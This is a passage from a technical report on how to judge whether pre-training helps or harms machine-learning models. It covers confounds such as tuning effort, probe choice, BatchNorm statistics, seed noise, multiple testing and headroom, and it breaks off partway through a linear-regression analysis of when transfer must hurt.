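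An even smaller change, to the design of BGRL's predictor, had a similar effect. The predictor is a small extra network that plays no part in the downstream task. The pre-trained GCN ended 1.6 points below its random-weight copy with one predictor design and 1.8 points above it with another. If Copetti and colleagues had tried only the first design, they would have reported negative transfer.

Tuning also changes the right reference, because it can change the network's width and depth. On CiteSeer, the best configuration from the search reached 71.7% and a random-weight copy of it scored 50.1%, so the gain was 21.5 points. A random-weight copy of the standard GCN, which had a different width and depth, scored 59.1%, so using it as the reference would have understated the gain as 12.6 points.

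### The measuring instrument

With frozen features, the result also depends on how the features are read out. The graph study by Copetti and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They pre-trained three architectures, a GCN, a GIN and a graph transformer, each with two layers and 256 numbers per node. They then froze the network and trained a probe to classify nodes. They ran the main experiments with ten random seeds.

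On Cora, a copy of the GCN with random weights reached 73.2% and the pre-trained GCN reached 80.1%, averaged over the eight methods. A simpler baseline, fixed propagation, reached 82.0% with no network to pre-train. It averages each paper's word features with those of the papers linked to it by citations, does this twice, and trains a classifier on the result.

Write a(R) for the accuracy with features R, where T stands for the pre-trained network, U for its random-weight copy and P for fixed propagation. The pre-training gain is G = a(T) − a(U), and the advantage over fixed propagation is D = a(T) − a(P). Then:

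G = D + [a(P) − a(U)]

On Cora, the pre-trained network scores 6.85 above the random-weight copy but 1.90 below the simple method. The gain from pre-training is positive only because the random-weight copy starts 8.75 below the simple method. The same pattern appears on the other graphs, which cover more citation networks, Amazon products and co-authors in computer science.

| Graph | Random-weight copy | Pre-trained | Fixed propagation | G | D |
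|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 | +6.9 | −1.9 |
| CiteSeer | 59.1 | 66.8 | 72.3 | +7.7 | −5.5 |
| PubMed | 73.9 | 79.5 | 79.7 | +5.6 | −0.2 |
| Amazon Computers | 87.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Coauthor CS | 91.1 | 92.4 | 93.1 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

These are averages over eight methods, but in practice people would use only one. When Copetti and colleagues tuned all eight and selected one on validation data, the selected method beat fixed propagation by 1.7 points on both Cora and PubMed.

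The choice of probe also matters. For each set of features, the scores above use whichever of two probes did better on validation data. With only the default probe, fixed propagation on CiteSeer would have scored 46.8% instead of 72.3%, and D would have been +19.5 instead of −5.5.

The gain over the random-weight copy is less secure than it looks too, because of a common type of layer. Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, keeps the numbers inside a network on a similar scale. For each feature x it computes:

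BN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other weights. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ² from the current batch and keeps a running average of both. Afterwards it uses those averages, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch.

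A newly initialised network has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, so its normalisation layer passes numbers through almost unchanged. The pre-trained network and its random-weight copy therefore differ in their stored statistics as well as their weights, so the comparison is not matched.

On Coauthor CS, the measured gain from pre-training depended heavily on the probe. Copetti and colleagues first used a linear classifier trained for 100 steps, as the code for some published methods does. The random-weight GCN scored 82.3% and the pre-trained ones 91.8%, a gain of 9.5 points. With their default probe, which trains for longer on standardised features, the same networks scored 90.7% and 92.2%, a gain of 1.5 points.

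They then reset the stored BatchNorm statistics and recomputed them by running the whole unlabelled graph through each network once, without changing any weights. With the short probe, the random-weight copy rose to 90.1% while the pre-trained networks stayed at 91.9%, so the gain from pre-training fell from 9.5 points to 1.8.

To check that scale was responsible, they left the statistics unchanged and multiplied each network's output by a single positive number, chosen so that the vectors had the same average length. This made the random-weight copy's vectors about 25 times longer. Across three seeds, the gain fell from 9.6 points to 1.2, and only the random-weight copy's score changed.

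Multiplying every feature by the same number adds no information, since a linear classifier can get the same answers by dividing its weights by that number. The short probe hadn't finished training. With 100 steps of about 0.01 each, a weight can move by roughly 1, which is probably too little when the features are 25 times too small.

Other multipliers gave misleading results. When Copetti and colleagues multiplied all the original features by 0.1, the short probe showed a gain of 66 points. When they multiplied them by 10, it showed a loss of 1.7 points, which looks like negative transfer. A short probe that standardised the features first showed a gain of 2.3 points whichever multiplier they used.

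So far the corrections have only shrunk a gain, but on other graphs they changed the sign of the effect. The table compares results with stored and recomputed statistics, using the default probe for both. In Roman-empire, the nodes are words from a Wikipedia article. On ogbn-arxiv, the task is to predict each paper's subject.

| Graph and architecture | Stored: random-weight copy | Stored: pre-trained | Gain | Recomputed: random-weight copy | Recomputed: pre-trained | Gain |
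|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire, GIN | 68.8 | 55.1 | −13.7 | 45.6 | 56.0 | +10.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv, GCN | 69.2 | 68.2 | −1.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv, GIN | 55.3 | 60.0 | +4.7 | 53.9 | 62.5 | +8.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv, transformer | 66.4 | 64.1 | −2.4 | 66.0 | 64.1 | −1.9 |

GIN's result on Roman-empire changes by 24 points, from a loss of 13.7 to a gain, when the pre-trained and random-weight copies use the same normalisation. Almost all of the change comes from the random-weight copy getting worse. In this matched comparison, the pre-trained weights are clearly better than random ones. But someone who wants good features could still use the random GIN with its initial statistics, since its 68.8% beats every pre-trained average in that row. The 13.7-point loss is real in that sense, but it isn't evidence that pre-training damaged the weights.

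On ogbn-arxiv, recomputing the statistics removes the GCN's small loss, but GIN's gain and the transformer's loss remain. The effect of pre-training therefore appears to change sign between GIN and the transformer. In a separate evaluation with stored statistics, six of the eight pre-training methods raised GIN's score and lowered the transformer's.

I'm less sure that the loss would persist with better tuning. Copetti and colleagues used one recipe for every network on this graph, with three seeds per configuration, and the BGRL result shows how much the recipe can matter there. The transformer's random-weight copy also scored 11 points higher than GIN's, so the transformer had less room to improve.

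BatchNorm can distort fine-tuning comparisons too. Detectors work on large images, so each GPU can hold only a couple at a time, and statistics from such small batches are unreliable. Fine-tuning avoids the problem by keeping the statistics from pre-training fixed, but a baseline trained from scratch has none. He and colleagues therefore replaced BatchNorm in both networks, either with a version that pools statistics across GPUs or with a layer that doesn't use batch statistics. Otherwise, the baseline would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to what a network learns in pre-training.

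### Chance

Even a fair comparison gives a different answer each time someone repeats it, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Researchers can reduce this noise by pairing the runs. They give both networks the same seed and the same data split, subtract one score from the other in each run, and then look at how much the differences vary. For two scores A and B:

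Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If an easy split raises both scores, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less than it would with unrelated runs.

Two runs with the same seed can still give different results, though. Copetti and colleagues trained the same graph networks twice with the same seeds, on different machines and software versions. GIN's accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer differed by 1.6 to 1.9 points on average, and by 7.5 points at most. A 2-point loss from a single run of a network like this is very weak evidence of negative transfer.

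Testing many models creates another problem, since some will show a gain or loss by luck. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) handle this carefully in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*. They compared seven pre-trained models with five random-weight copies of each. They froze all the models and trained four kinds of classifier on their features, using up to 27 datasets in which each example consists of several signals recorded over time. Averaging over the copies and classifiers gave 183 pairs of scores. The pre-trained model scored higher in 127 pairs, lower in 53 and the same in three, with an average gain of 2.6 points.

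For each model, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if pre-training had no effect. Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant, but with seven independent tests at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%.

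Holm's correction deals with this by making the threshold harder to pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by seven, the next by six and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it. The table shows all seven corrections. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Won / tied / lost | Mean gain | Raw p | Multiplied by | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
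| NuTime | 21 / 0 / 5 | +5.2 | < 0.001 | 7 | 0.002 |
| MOMENT-Small | 21 / 1 / 4 | +2.3 | 0.011 | 6 | 0.066 |
| UniTS | 18 / 1 / 8 | +2.2 | 0.021 | 5 | 0.107 |
| Mantis | 18 / 1 / 7 | +2.6 | 0.053 | 4 | 0.210 |
| MOMENT-Large | 16 / 0 / 10 | +1.8 | 0.075 | 3 | 0.225 |
| MantisV2 | 16 / 0 / 10 | +2.6 | 0.116 | 2 | 0.233 |
| MOMENT-Base | 17 / 0 / 9 | +1.4 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.233 |

Three models have p-values below 0.05 before the correction, and only NuTime does after it. Pre-training may still have helped the other six, since all seven averages are positive and about 26 datasets are too few to detect a small gain reliably. A test that pools all 183 pairs gives a p-value below 0.001. However, the same datasets recur for every model, so the pairs aren't independent, and Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim treat this test as secondary.

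A researcher who tested only one model on one dataset could have reported any of the 53 losses as negative transfer, though it might have been noise. Even NuTime, the model with the clearest benefit, lost on five datasets. The gain also depended on the classifier. Mantis gained 0.4 points with a linear classifier and 4.7 with a nonlinear one. The study used only one set of pre-trained weights per model, so it didn't measure how much the results would vary if the pre-training were repeated.

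When pre-training appears to help one architecture and hurt another, researchers should test the difference between the two gains. Suppose one architecture gains 2.5 points and another loses 0.5, and each figure has a standard error of 1.2 points. (The standard error is the typical error of an estimate, and an effect usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.) The difference is 3.0 points and, if the estimates are independent, its standard error is √(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7. The difference is therefore not significant, even though the first gain is significant and the second isn't, so these results don't establish that the architecture matters.

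The evidence for a difference between GIN and GAT in chemistry is much stronger. Pre-training raised GIN's score by 7.2 points on average and lowered GAT's by 6.5, a difference of 13.7 points. GIN's gain exceeded GAT's on all eight datasets, by 7.6 to 25.5 points. If the choice between GIN and GAT made no difference, each dataset would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all eight would agree would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. Hu and colleagues tested four architectures, which makes six possible pairs. Multiplying by six to correct for this gives 0.047, just under 0.05.

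A convincing reversal needs a clear gain for one architecture, a clear loss for another and a clear difference between them. A significant difference alone isn't enough, because both architectures might have gained by different amounts. On the protein graphs, GIN's gain exceeded GAT's by 9.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 if the runs are independent, so the architectures clearly responded differently. But GAT's own change was within the noise, so this result doesn't show a reversal. GAT's chemistry result meets all three conditions, since its score fell on every dataset.

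Readers can also work out the difference between two gains when a paper reports neither gain. Shahriar compared two small image networks, MobileNetV3-Small and the newer MobileNetV4-Conv-S. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3-Small led by 2.55 points when both were trained from scratch and by 0.16 when both were pre-trained, so pre-training added 2.39 points more to MobileNetV4-Conv-S. However, each network had its own pre-training recipe, and Shahriar trained each one once.

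### Losses inside an average

Shahriar compared pairs of image networks with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. The number of examples that each network alone gets right is also useful, because a pre-trained model with a better average can still do worse on particular examples.

Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, counted them for language. They pre-trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, on news text, then fine-tuned it to label the words in tweets. They compared it with the same network trained on the tweets from scratch, and split the gain into two parts:

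gain = (words corrected − words spoiled) / all words

A word is corrected if the scratch baseline labelled it wrongly and the fine-tuned model labelled it correctly, and spoiled if the reverse happened. On TChunk, where the task is to group the words in tweets into phrases, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of the words and spoiled about 1.7%, for a gain of 3 points. That is roughly 105 corrected and 38 spoiled out of the 2,242 words in the validation set. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance, although words in the same tweet aren't fully independent.

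Meftah and colleagues call the spoiled share hidden negative transfer. This is looser than defining negative transfer as a pre-training gain below zero, because the model improved overall. Two networks trained from scratch with different seeds would also disagree about some words, so part of the 1.7% is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

Many of the errors they list follow a pattern, though. In news text, a capital letter inside a sentence usually marks a name, and the fine-tuned model labelled tweeted words such as "Night" and "Charity" as names. It also tended to treat "'s" as a possessive where the writer meant "is", and it made errors on abbreviations such as "nvr" for "never". The scratch baseline, trained only on tweets, got these cases right.

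The average does not show this. If the downstream task contained more words of this kind, the same fine-tuned model could score below its baseline.

### A checklist

Before reporting that pre-training hurt a model, a researcher can work through these steps:

1. Train each network until its validation score stops improving, and compare the best point of each.
2. Search the learning rate and other settings separately for the pre-trained model and the baseline, with the same effort for both. Try the pre-training recipe that the method's developers published.
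3. If tuning changes the architecture, build a new reference from the changed architecture.
4. With frozen features, recompute the normalisation statistics for both networks, standardise the features and train the probe until it converges. See whether a second kind of probe gives the same sign.
5. Use several seeds, the same ones for both networks, and report how much the differences vary.
6. Correct for the number of models tested. For a sign reversal, test both gains and the difference between them.
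7. Count the examples that pre-training corrected and spoiled, and read through some of the spoiled ones.
8. Include a simple method with no pre-training, scored with a probe that suits it.

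## Does pre-training help less when the model is already good?

Even a fair comparison can show a small or negative gain. Researchers often put this down to headroom, the distance between the reference score and the best score attainable on the task. A model that already does well from scratch leaves pre-training little to add. If R is the reference score and C the best attainable score, the pre-trained model can't exceed C, so:

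pre-training gain ≤ C − R

Nobody knows C for a real task, but it is at least as high as the best score anyone has reached. This lower bound is often enough to show that a model still had room to improve.

*SPECTRE* (2025) pre-trained models for muscle recordings on data from a different type of electrode. Its more refined architectures then scored about the same as with supervised training alone, while a simpler baseline benefited more clearly. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between electrodes, and adds that the refined architectures already did well without pre-training. But scores without pre-training can't explain another of its results. Two versions of the same network, with the same score from scratch, were pre-trained on different tasks, and one gained more than the other.

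### Better detectors, smaller gains

The best-known evidence for the headroom explanation comes from object detection. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, trained a detector with an EfficientNet-B7 backbone on COCO, starting from random or ImageNet weights. They improved the baseline by using more of the labelled photographs and by strengthening data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The weakest of their four augmentation settings only flipped the images and resized them slightly, and the strongest also applied random distortions and much larger changes of size.

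They also tried self-training on the same ImageNet photographs. They trained a detector on COCO, used it to label the objects in those photographs, and then trained a new detector on both datasets. The table gives average precision, with gains calculated from the published scores.

| Augmentation | COCO labels used | Scratch | ImageNet pre-trained | Pre-training gain | Self-training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
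| Weakest | 100% | 39.2 | 39.5 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Second | 100% | 41.5 | 40.7 | −0.8 | +1.5 |
| Third | 100% | 43.9 | 43.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Strongest | 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| Strongest | 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| Strongest | 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

ImageNet pre-training helped less when the detector trained from scratch was already better, and it eventually hurt. Zoph and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving, so short training can't explain the harm. The harm was small but appeared in four of the six settings.

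Shrinking headroom should reduce a gain without making it negative, as in the self-training column, where the gain fell from 3.4 to 1.3 points as the baseline improved. With strong augmentation and all the labels, self-training showed that the detector could still improve by at least 1.3 points, yet pre-training on the same ImageNet photographs made it 1 point worse. Zoph and colleagues reached 54.3 with a different detector and another set of unlabelled images, so much higher scores were possible on the task.

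The baseline score doesn't predict whether pre-training helps or hurts. With weak augmentation and all the labels, the detector scored 39.2 from scratch, and pre-training helped slightly. With strong augmentation and half the labels, it scored 39.6 from scratch, and pre-training lowered its score by 0.8 points.

With better pre-trained weights, pre-training began to hurt only when more labels were available. ImageNet weights trained with another 300 million unlabelled images raised the score by 5.2 points with 20% of the labels and by 0.3 with half of them, but lowered it by 0.5 with all of them.

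### Better input features for molecules

Sun, Dai and Yu (2022) found a similar pattern in chemistry in *Does GNN Pretraining Help Molecular Representation?* They used GIN, the graph network that gained most in Hu and colleagues' experiments, with either the same basic atom and bond features or a richer set. The richer set added both chemical information, such as ring membership, and standard numerical descriptors of the whole molecule.

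Sun and colleagues also split the data in two ways. The scaffold split makes the training and test molecules as different as possible in their core structures. The balanced split adds randomness, which makes the test easier. They searched seven learning rates for each set-up and averaged three runs. The table shows the mean ROC-AUC over five datasets for models trained from scratch, and the gain from each kind of pre-training.

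| Split | Features | Scratch | Predicting an atom's surroundings | Laboratory results | Masked atoms, then laboratory results | Surroundings, then laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Basic | 68.7 | +1.8 | +1.3 | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Scaffold | Rich | 71.8 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Balanced | Basic | 76.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Balanced | Rich | 78.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.6 |

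On the scaffold split, rich features raised the baseline by 3.1 points and roughly halved the gains from the two-stage recipes, but the gain from pre-training on laboratory results alone didn't shrink. On the balanced split, most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

Tuning also reduced the benefit of pre-training. With the default learning rate and a single data split, Sun and colleagues reproduced the published advantage of pre-training. When they searched the learning rates and averaged over three balanced splits, self-supervised pre-training no longer made a clear difference.

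The individual datasets don't follow the pattern of smaller gains for better models. With rich features on the scaffold split, GIN scored 74.8 from scratch on BBBP, a brain-penetration task, and lost 1.0 to 2.0 points with the three pre-training recipes that used laboratory results. On BACE, an enzyme-binding task, it started higher, at 80.1, and gained 3.1 to 4.3 points.

A better baseline may also gain less from pre-training because whatever improved it supplies the same information. If the descriptors already encode rings and acidity, the network gains less from learning about them in pre-training, even when its score is far from any ceiling. Near a ceiling, every addition should help less, whereas overlap should weaken only additions that repeat information the network already has. The detector results favour overlap, because self-training still helped after pre-training had stopped helping.

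*Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) tests whether pre-trained features add anything to a standard description of a molecule. On the HIV dataset, a probe on frozen pre-trained features scored 0.788 ROC-AUC, compared with 0.665 for a copy of the network with random weights. A Morgan fingerprint, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no values recording which small structures a molecule contains, scored 0.805. Adding the pre-trained features to the fingerprint raised its score to 0.832, while adding features from the untrained network lowered it by 0.003. The pre-trained features therefore contained information that the fingerprint lacked, though the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.003 to 0.054. Fine-tuning the same network gave at most a weak gain that depended on how the data were split.

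### Saturation

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) looked for a limit to the benefits of pre-training in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*. They collected results on about 25 downstream tasks from more than 4,800 image networks of three architecture types, pre-trained on either 303 million or 14 million labelled images. In most tests, they trained a probe on frozen features with a few labelled examples per class.

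As the networks improved at the pre-training task, their downstream accuracy levelled off, usually well below 100%. Abnar and colleagues fitted this curve:

e(downstream) = k · e(pre-training)^α + e(IR)

Each e is an error, and k and α are constants for a given pair of tasks. The last term, the irreducible error, is the downstream error that remains when the network makes no mistakes on the pre-training task. If it is 0.2, downstream accuracy can't exceed 80%, however good the pre-training becomes.

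The downstream task doesn't set this limit. The irreducible error changed when Abnar and colleagues changed the pre-training data or the number of labelled examples, and a limit set by the task wouldn't depend on the pre-training data. For images of colorectal tissue, features from the fifth or sixth layer of the pre-trained network also did better than features from its last layers, so there was still room for improvement.

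The study measures whether better pre-training keeps helping. It has no scratch baseline, so it can't measure the gain from pre-training itself. It shows that better pre-training can stop improving results long before the task is solved.

### More labels

Two benchmarks from 2026 show that the gain from pre-training doesn't always shrink as labelled data accumulates. On the headroom account, the gain should be largest when labels are scarce and then shrink, because more labelled data usually improves the scratch baseline. The detector experiment followed this pattern.

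Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten pre-trained models on brain recordings and trained the same architectures from scratch, using between 2% and 100% of the labelled data. The mean gain from pre-training rose from 0.4% with 2% of the labels to 8.2% with all of them, and all ten models gained on average once they had at least a quarter of the labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs enough labelled examples to connect its general features to the task. With 2% of the labels, both versions may also have learned so little that their scores could hardly differ.

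In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied two models pre-trained to forecast time series, Reverso and the much larger Chronos-Bolt. They compared a probe on each model's frozen features with the same probe on features from a copy with random weights. They used six datasets from MONSTER, a collection of large time-series classification problems. The table gives the gains in accuracy points with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels. The last column compares the best pre-trained features with the best of four methods that need no pre-training.

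| Dataset | Reverso gain | Chronos-Bolt gain | Best pre-trained features minus best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCIActivity (phone motion) | 10.4 / 7.5 / 6.0 | 22.9 / 8.5 / 7.0 | −16.9 / −5.1 / −1.9 |
| WISDM2 (phone motion) | 6.8 / 5.7 / 4.8 | 6.9 / 4.1 / 3.4 | −4.8 / −4.1 / −2.4 |
| CrowdSourced (brain recordings) | 3.0 / 3.1 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.0 / −0.5 | +0.3 / −1.3 / −0.3 |
| InsectSound (wingbeats) | 2.1 / 4.5 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 6.1 / 6.0 | −3.9 / −6.0 / −7.2 |
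| FordChallenge (vehicle sensors) | 1.2 / 2.3 / not run | 3.1 / 4.6 / not run | −11.1 / −8.9 / not run |
| LenDB (seismograms) | 10.5 / 10.4 / 10.4 | 16.9 / 15.2 / 15.2 | −0.7 / −1.2 / −1.1 |

The gain shrank with more labels on the two phone-motion datasets, grew on the wingbeat and vehicle datasets, and hardly changed on the seismograms. On the brain recordings, most of the gains were too uncertain to show a trend. Jain and colleagues used a single random-weight copy of each model, so some of the smaller changes may depend on that copy.

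Scarce labels leave a lot of room for improvement, but pre-training doesn't necessarily fill it. With 1% of the labels on UCIActivity, Chronos-Bolt gained 22.9 points, yet the best method without pre-training was still 16.9 points ahead of the best pre-trained features. *Do sEMG Foundation Models Improve Cross-Subject Generalisation?* (2026) reports that on muscle recordings from new people, with few labels, older classifiers using hand-designed features matched or beat the pre-trained models.

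### Comparing architectures

Headroom could explain a sign reversal only if it differed between architectures on the same task. In the chemistry experiments, GIN and GAT started almost level, and pre-training raised GIN to 74.2. Since a score of at least 74.2 was attainable, both networks had more than 7 points of headroom, yet GAT lost 6.5 points.

The protein results seem to fit the headroom explanation better. GAT had the highest score from scratch, 68.2, and hardly changed with pre-training, while GCN and GIN started lowest and gained most. Across the four architectures, the correlation between scratch score and gain is −0.86. But here too, GIN reached 74.2 after pre-training, so GAT had at least 6 points of room to improve.

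A correlation like this is also much weaker evidence than it looks. The gain is the pre-trained score minus the scratch score, so the scratch score is on both sides of the comparison, with a minus sign on one of them. Write x for the scratch score, y for the pre-trained score and ρ for the correlation between them. If x and y vary equally across architectures, then:

cor(x, y − x) = −√((1 − ρ) / 2)

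If baseline and pre-trained scores have equal variance and are unrelated (ρ = 0), the correlation between baseline and gain is −0.71. With ρ = 0.9 it is still −0.22. A researcher who filled both columns of a table with random numbers would find that the rows with the lowest baselines tended to gain most. This happens because a low random number is usually followed by a higher one, not because of a ceiling on performance.

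Chance in the training runs adds to the problem. If one architecture's scratch run happens to score 2 points too high, its gain comes out 2 points too low. Statisticians call the earlier problem mathematical coupling and this one regression to the mean. Both are familiar in medicine, where researchers ask whether the sickest patients improve most. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) derives the general relationship and finds that the correlation between baseline and change is usually negative. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) explains the same pitfalls with simulated data on children's body mass index.

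Oldham's 1962 remedy is to correlate the gain with the sum of the two scores instead of the baseline. This correlation is zero whenever the two scores have equal variance, whatever the value of ρ. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke recovery, recommends looking directly at the ratio of the two variances. If pre-training helps weak architectures more than strong ones, it should bring their scores closer together, so the ratio of pre-trained to baseline variance should be below 1.

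The next table applies these methods to four comparisons from earlier in the report. The papers don't report these figures, which are calculated from their published averages. The column for coupling alone uses the formula above with each comparison's ρ.

| Comparison | Architectures | Scratch score and gain | From coupling alone | Sum of scores and gain | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
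| Muscle recordings | 9 | −0.30 | −0.36 | +0.07 | 1.10 |
| Brain recordings | 6 | −0.52 | −0.53 | +0.02 | 1.03 |
| Brain recordings without BIOT | 5 | −0.93 | −0.51 | −0.80 | 0.14 |
| Graphs, proteins | 4 | −0.86 | −0.90 | +0.39 | 1.91 |
| Graphs, chemistry | 4 | +0.32 | −0.52 | +0.96 | 37 |

Across the nine models of Wu and colleagues, the correlation between scratch score and gain is −0.30. Coupling alone would produce −0.36, so this correlation is not evidence of a headroom effect. It is also too small to be significant at the usual level, which with nine models requires a correlation beyond about ±0.67. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.43 between the gain and the fine-tuned score, which they describe as not strong. Coupling would produce about +0.36 here, because the gain is the fine-tuned score minus the scratch score.

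The protein correlation of −0.86 is likewise no stronger than coupling predicts.

The scores converge only on the brain recordings, and that result depends on leaving out BIOT, as Širca and colleagues did in their later analyses. Without BIOT, the scratch scores range from 0.475 to 0.730 and the pre-trained scores from 0.715 to 0.796. Some of this convergence comes from BrainOmni, whose scratch baseline failed to train on most tasks. It also isn't clear that a ceiling is responsible. CBraMod had the best scratch score, 0.730, and gained only 0.012 from pre-training, but NeuroRVQ reached 0.796 on the same tasks after pre-training.

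The chemistry row shows that Oldham's method has a weakness too. If architectures respond very differently to pre-training for reasons unrelated to their baselines, the pre-trained scores spread out and the correlation becomes positive. The +0.96 comes mostly from GAT's large drop and doesn't mean that strong architectures gain more.

No formula can settle the question with only a handful of architectures. It is better to use one set of runs to rank the baselines and another to calculate the gains, so that a lucky run can't affect both. It is better still to improve one architecture's baseline on purpose and measure its gain again, as Zoph and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did.

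### Points, errors and odds

Whether strong models gain less also depends on how the gain is measured. Increases in accuracy from 50% to 52% and from 96% to 98% are both 2 points, but the second halves the error rate.

One alternative is the share of the remaining error that pre-training removes, (y − x) / (1 − x). Another is the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The table applies all three scales to comparisons from earlier sections. The two graph results use frozen features and average over eight pre-training methods.

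| Comparison | Reference | Pre-trained | Points | Share of error removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on CiteSeer | 59.1 | 66.8 | +7.7 | 19% | +0.33 |
| GCN on Cora | 73.2 | 80.1 | +6.9 | 26% | +0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B5 on single cells | 88.0 | 91.4 | +3.4 | 28% | +0.37 |
| MOMENT-B on NinaPro DB7 | 67.1 | 40.5 | −26.6 | −81% | −1.10 |

CiteSeer ranks first when gains are measured in points, single cells rank first in share of error, and Cora ranks first in log-odds. Whether pre-training helped one model more than another can therefore depend on the scale.

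No scale for accuracy is neutral. Abnar and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the error to log-odds, because log-odds are symmetrical around 50%, so going from 1% to 2% accuracy counts as much as going from 98% to 99%. Rescaling also doesn't remove the coupling problem, since the baseline is still part of the calculation. Tu (2016) shows in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* that the usual test is also misleading for percentage changes.

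The sign of a gain is more robust. All these scales rise whenever accuracy rises, so a pre-trained model that scores lower on one scores lower on the others. MOMENT-B's loss therefore holds on all these scales, as does any sign reversal between architectures on a single dataset.

This doesn't hold for averages over datasets. Suppose pre-training takes a model from 50% to 56% on one dataset and from 95% to 90% on another. The average change is +0.5 points, but in log-odds it is −0.25, because log-odds give more weight to changes near the top of the scale. Small average losses, such as PatchTST's 0.6 points on muscle recordings, could change sign when averaged in log-odds. The reversal between GIN and GAT in chemistry would remain, since pre-training raised GIN's score on all eight datasets and lowered GAT's on all eight.

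Unlike a change of scale, switching to a different performance measure can reverse a result even on a single dataset. In the muscle benchmark, the pre-trained model won 106 of 171 comparisons on accuracy but only 100 on macro-F1, so the winner must have changed in at least six.

### When a ceiling contributes to a loss

Each architecture may have its own ceiling, and GAT's may be lower than GIN's. Limited headroom could then explain why GAT gains little or nothing from pre-training, but not why it would get worse, because an architecture's ceiling can't be lower than the score it already reaches from scratch.

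A low ceiling can make an existing harm more visible, however. Suppose pre-training would raise a model's score by 5 points on half the datasets and lower it by 5 on the other half. Far from the ceiling, the average change is zero. If the model is 1 point below the ceiling on every dataset, it can gain only 1 point where pre-training helps but still loses 5 where it hurts, so the average change is −2 points. The ceiling produces this average loss by limiting the gains, but the 5-point drops have some other cause.

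Choosing the best result has a similar effect. If researchers train many configurations from scratch and keep the highest score, part of that score is probably luck, and an equally good pre-trained model will tend to score lower.

Neither effect accounts for GAT's loss in chemistry, since its baseline was the lowest of the four and well below the ceiling.

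## What does theory say about when pre-training must hurt?

Limited room for improvement can reduce the gain from pre-training to zero, but it can't make the gain negative. Linear regression is the simplest setting where a negative gain follows from the algebra, and it also shows how the same source can help one model and hurt another.

### The simplest case

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. Suppose there are n training examples, and in each one y is the sum of the inputs weighted by the true target weights w, plus random noise of variance s². Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example. The algebra is easiest with an orthogonal design, X'X = nI, where the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1.

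Least squares, the standard way of training from scratch, then gives:

ŵ = X'y / n = w + X'(noise) / n

Each estimated weight is the true weight plus a random error of variance s²/n. Adding up the d weights gives the expected squared error of the scratch model:

a = s²d / n

Weights v taken unchanged from a source task don't depend on the target data, so they have no random error from it. Their error is the squared bias, b = |v − w|², which is the squared distance between the source and target weights. Pre-training hurts when b is larger than the variance a of weights learned from the target data.

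Let s² = 1, n = 1,000 and b = 0.1. Training from scratch gives an error of 0.2 for a model with 200 weights and 0.05 for a model with 50 weights. Using the source weights gives both models an error of 0.1, which halves the larger model's error and doubles the smaller model's. The effect of pre-training therefore reverses sign between the two models, and it hurts the one that has the lower error from scratch.

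The two errors are equal when n = s²d/b, which is 500 examples for the small model and 2,000 for the large one. Pre-training helps both models below 500 examples and hurts both above 2,000, so the reversal occurs only between those sizes.

The example assumes the source is equally far from the target for both models. For real architectures with different numbers of weights, the distances would probably differ, which could strengthen or remove the reversal.

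### Blending source and target

Few people use source weights entirely unchanged. Suppose the final model is a blend, with a share q of the source weights and 1 − q of the scratch weights. The random errors in the scratch weights average to zero, so the cross term drops out and the expected error is:

q²b + (1 − q)²a

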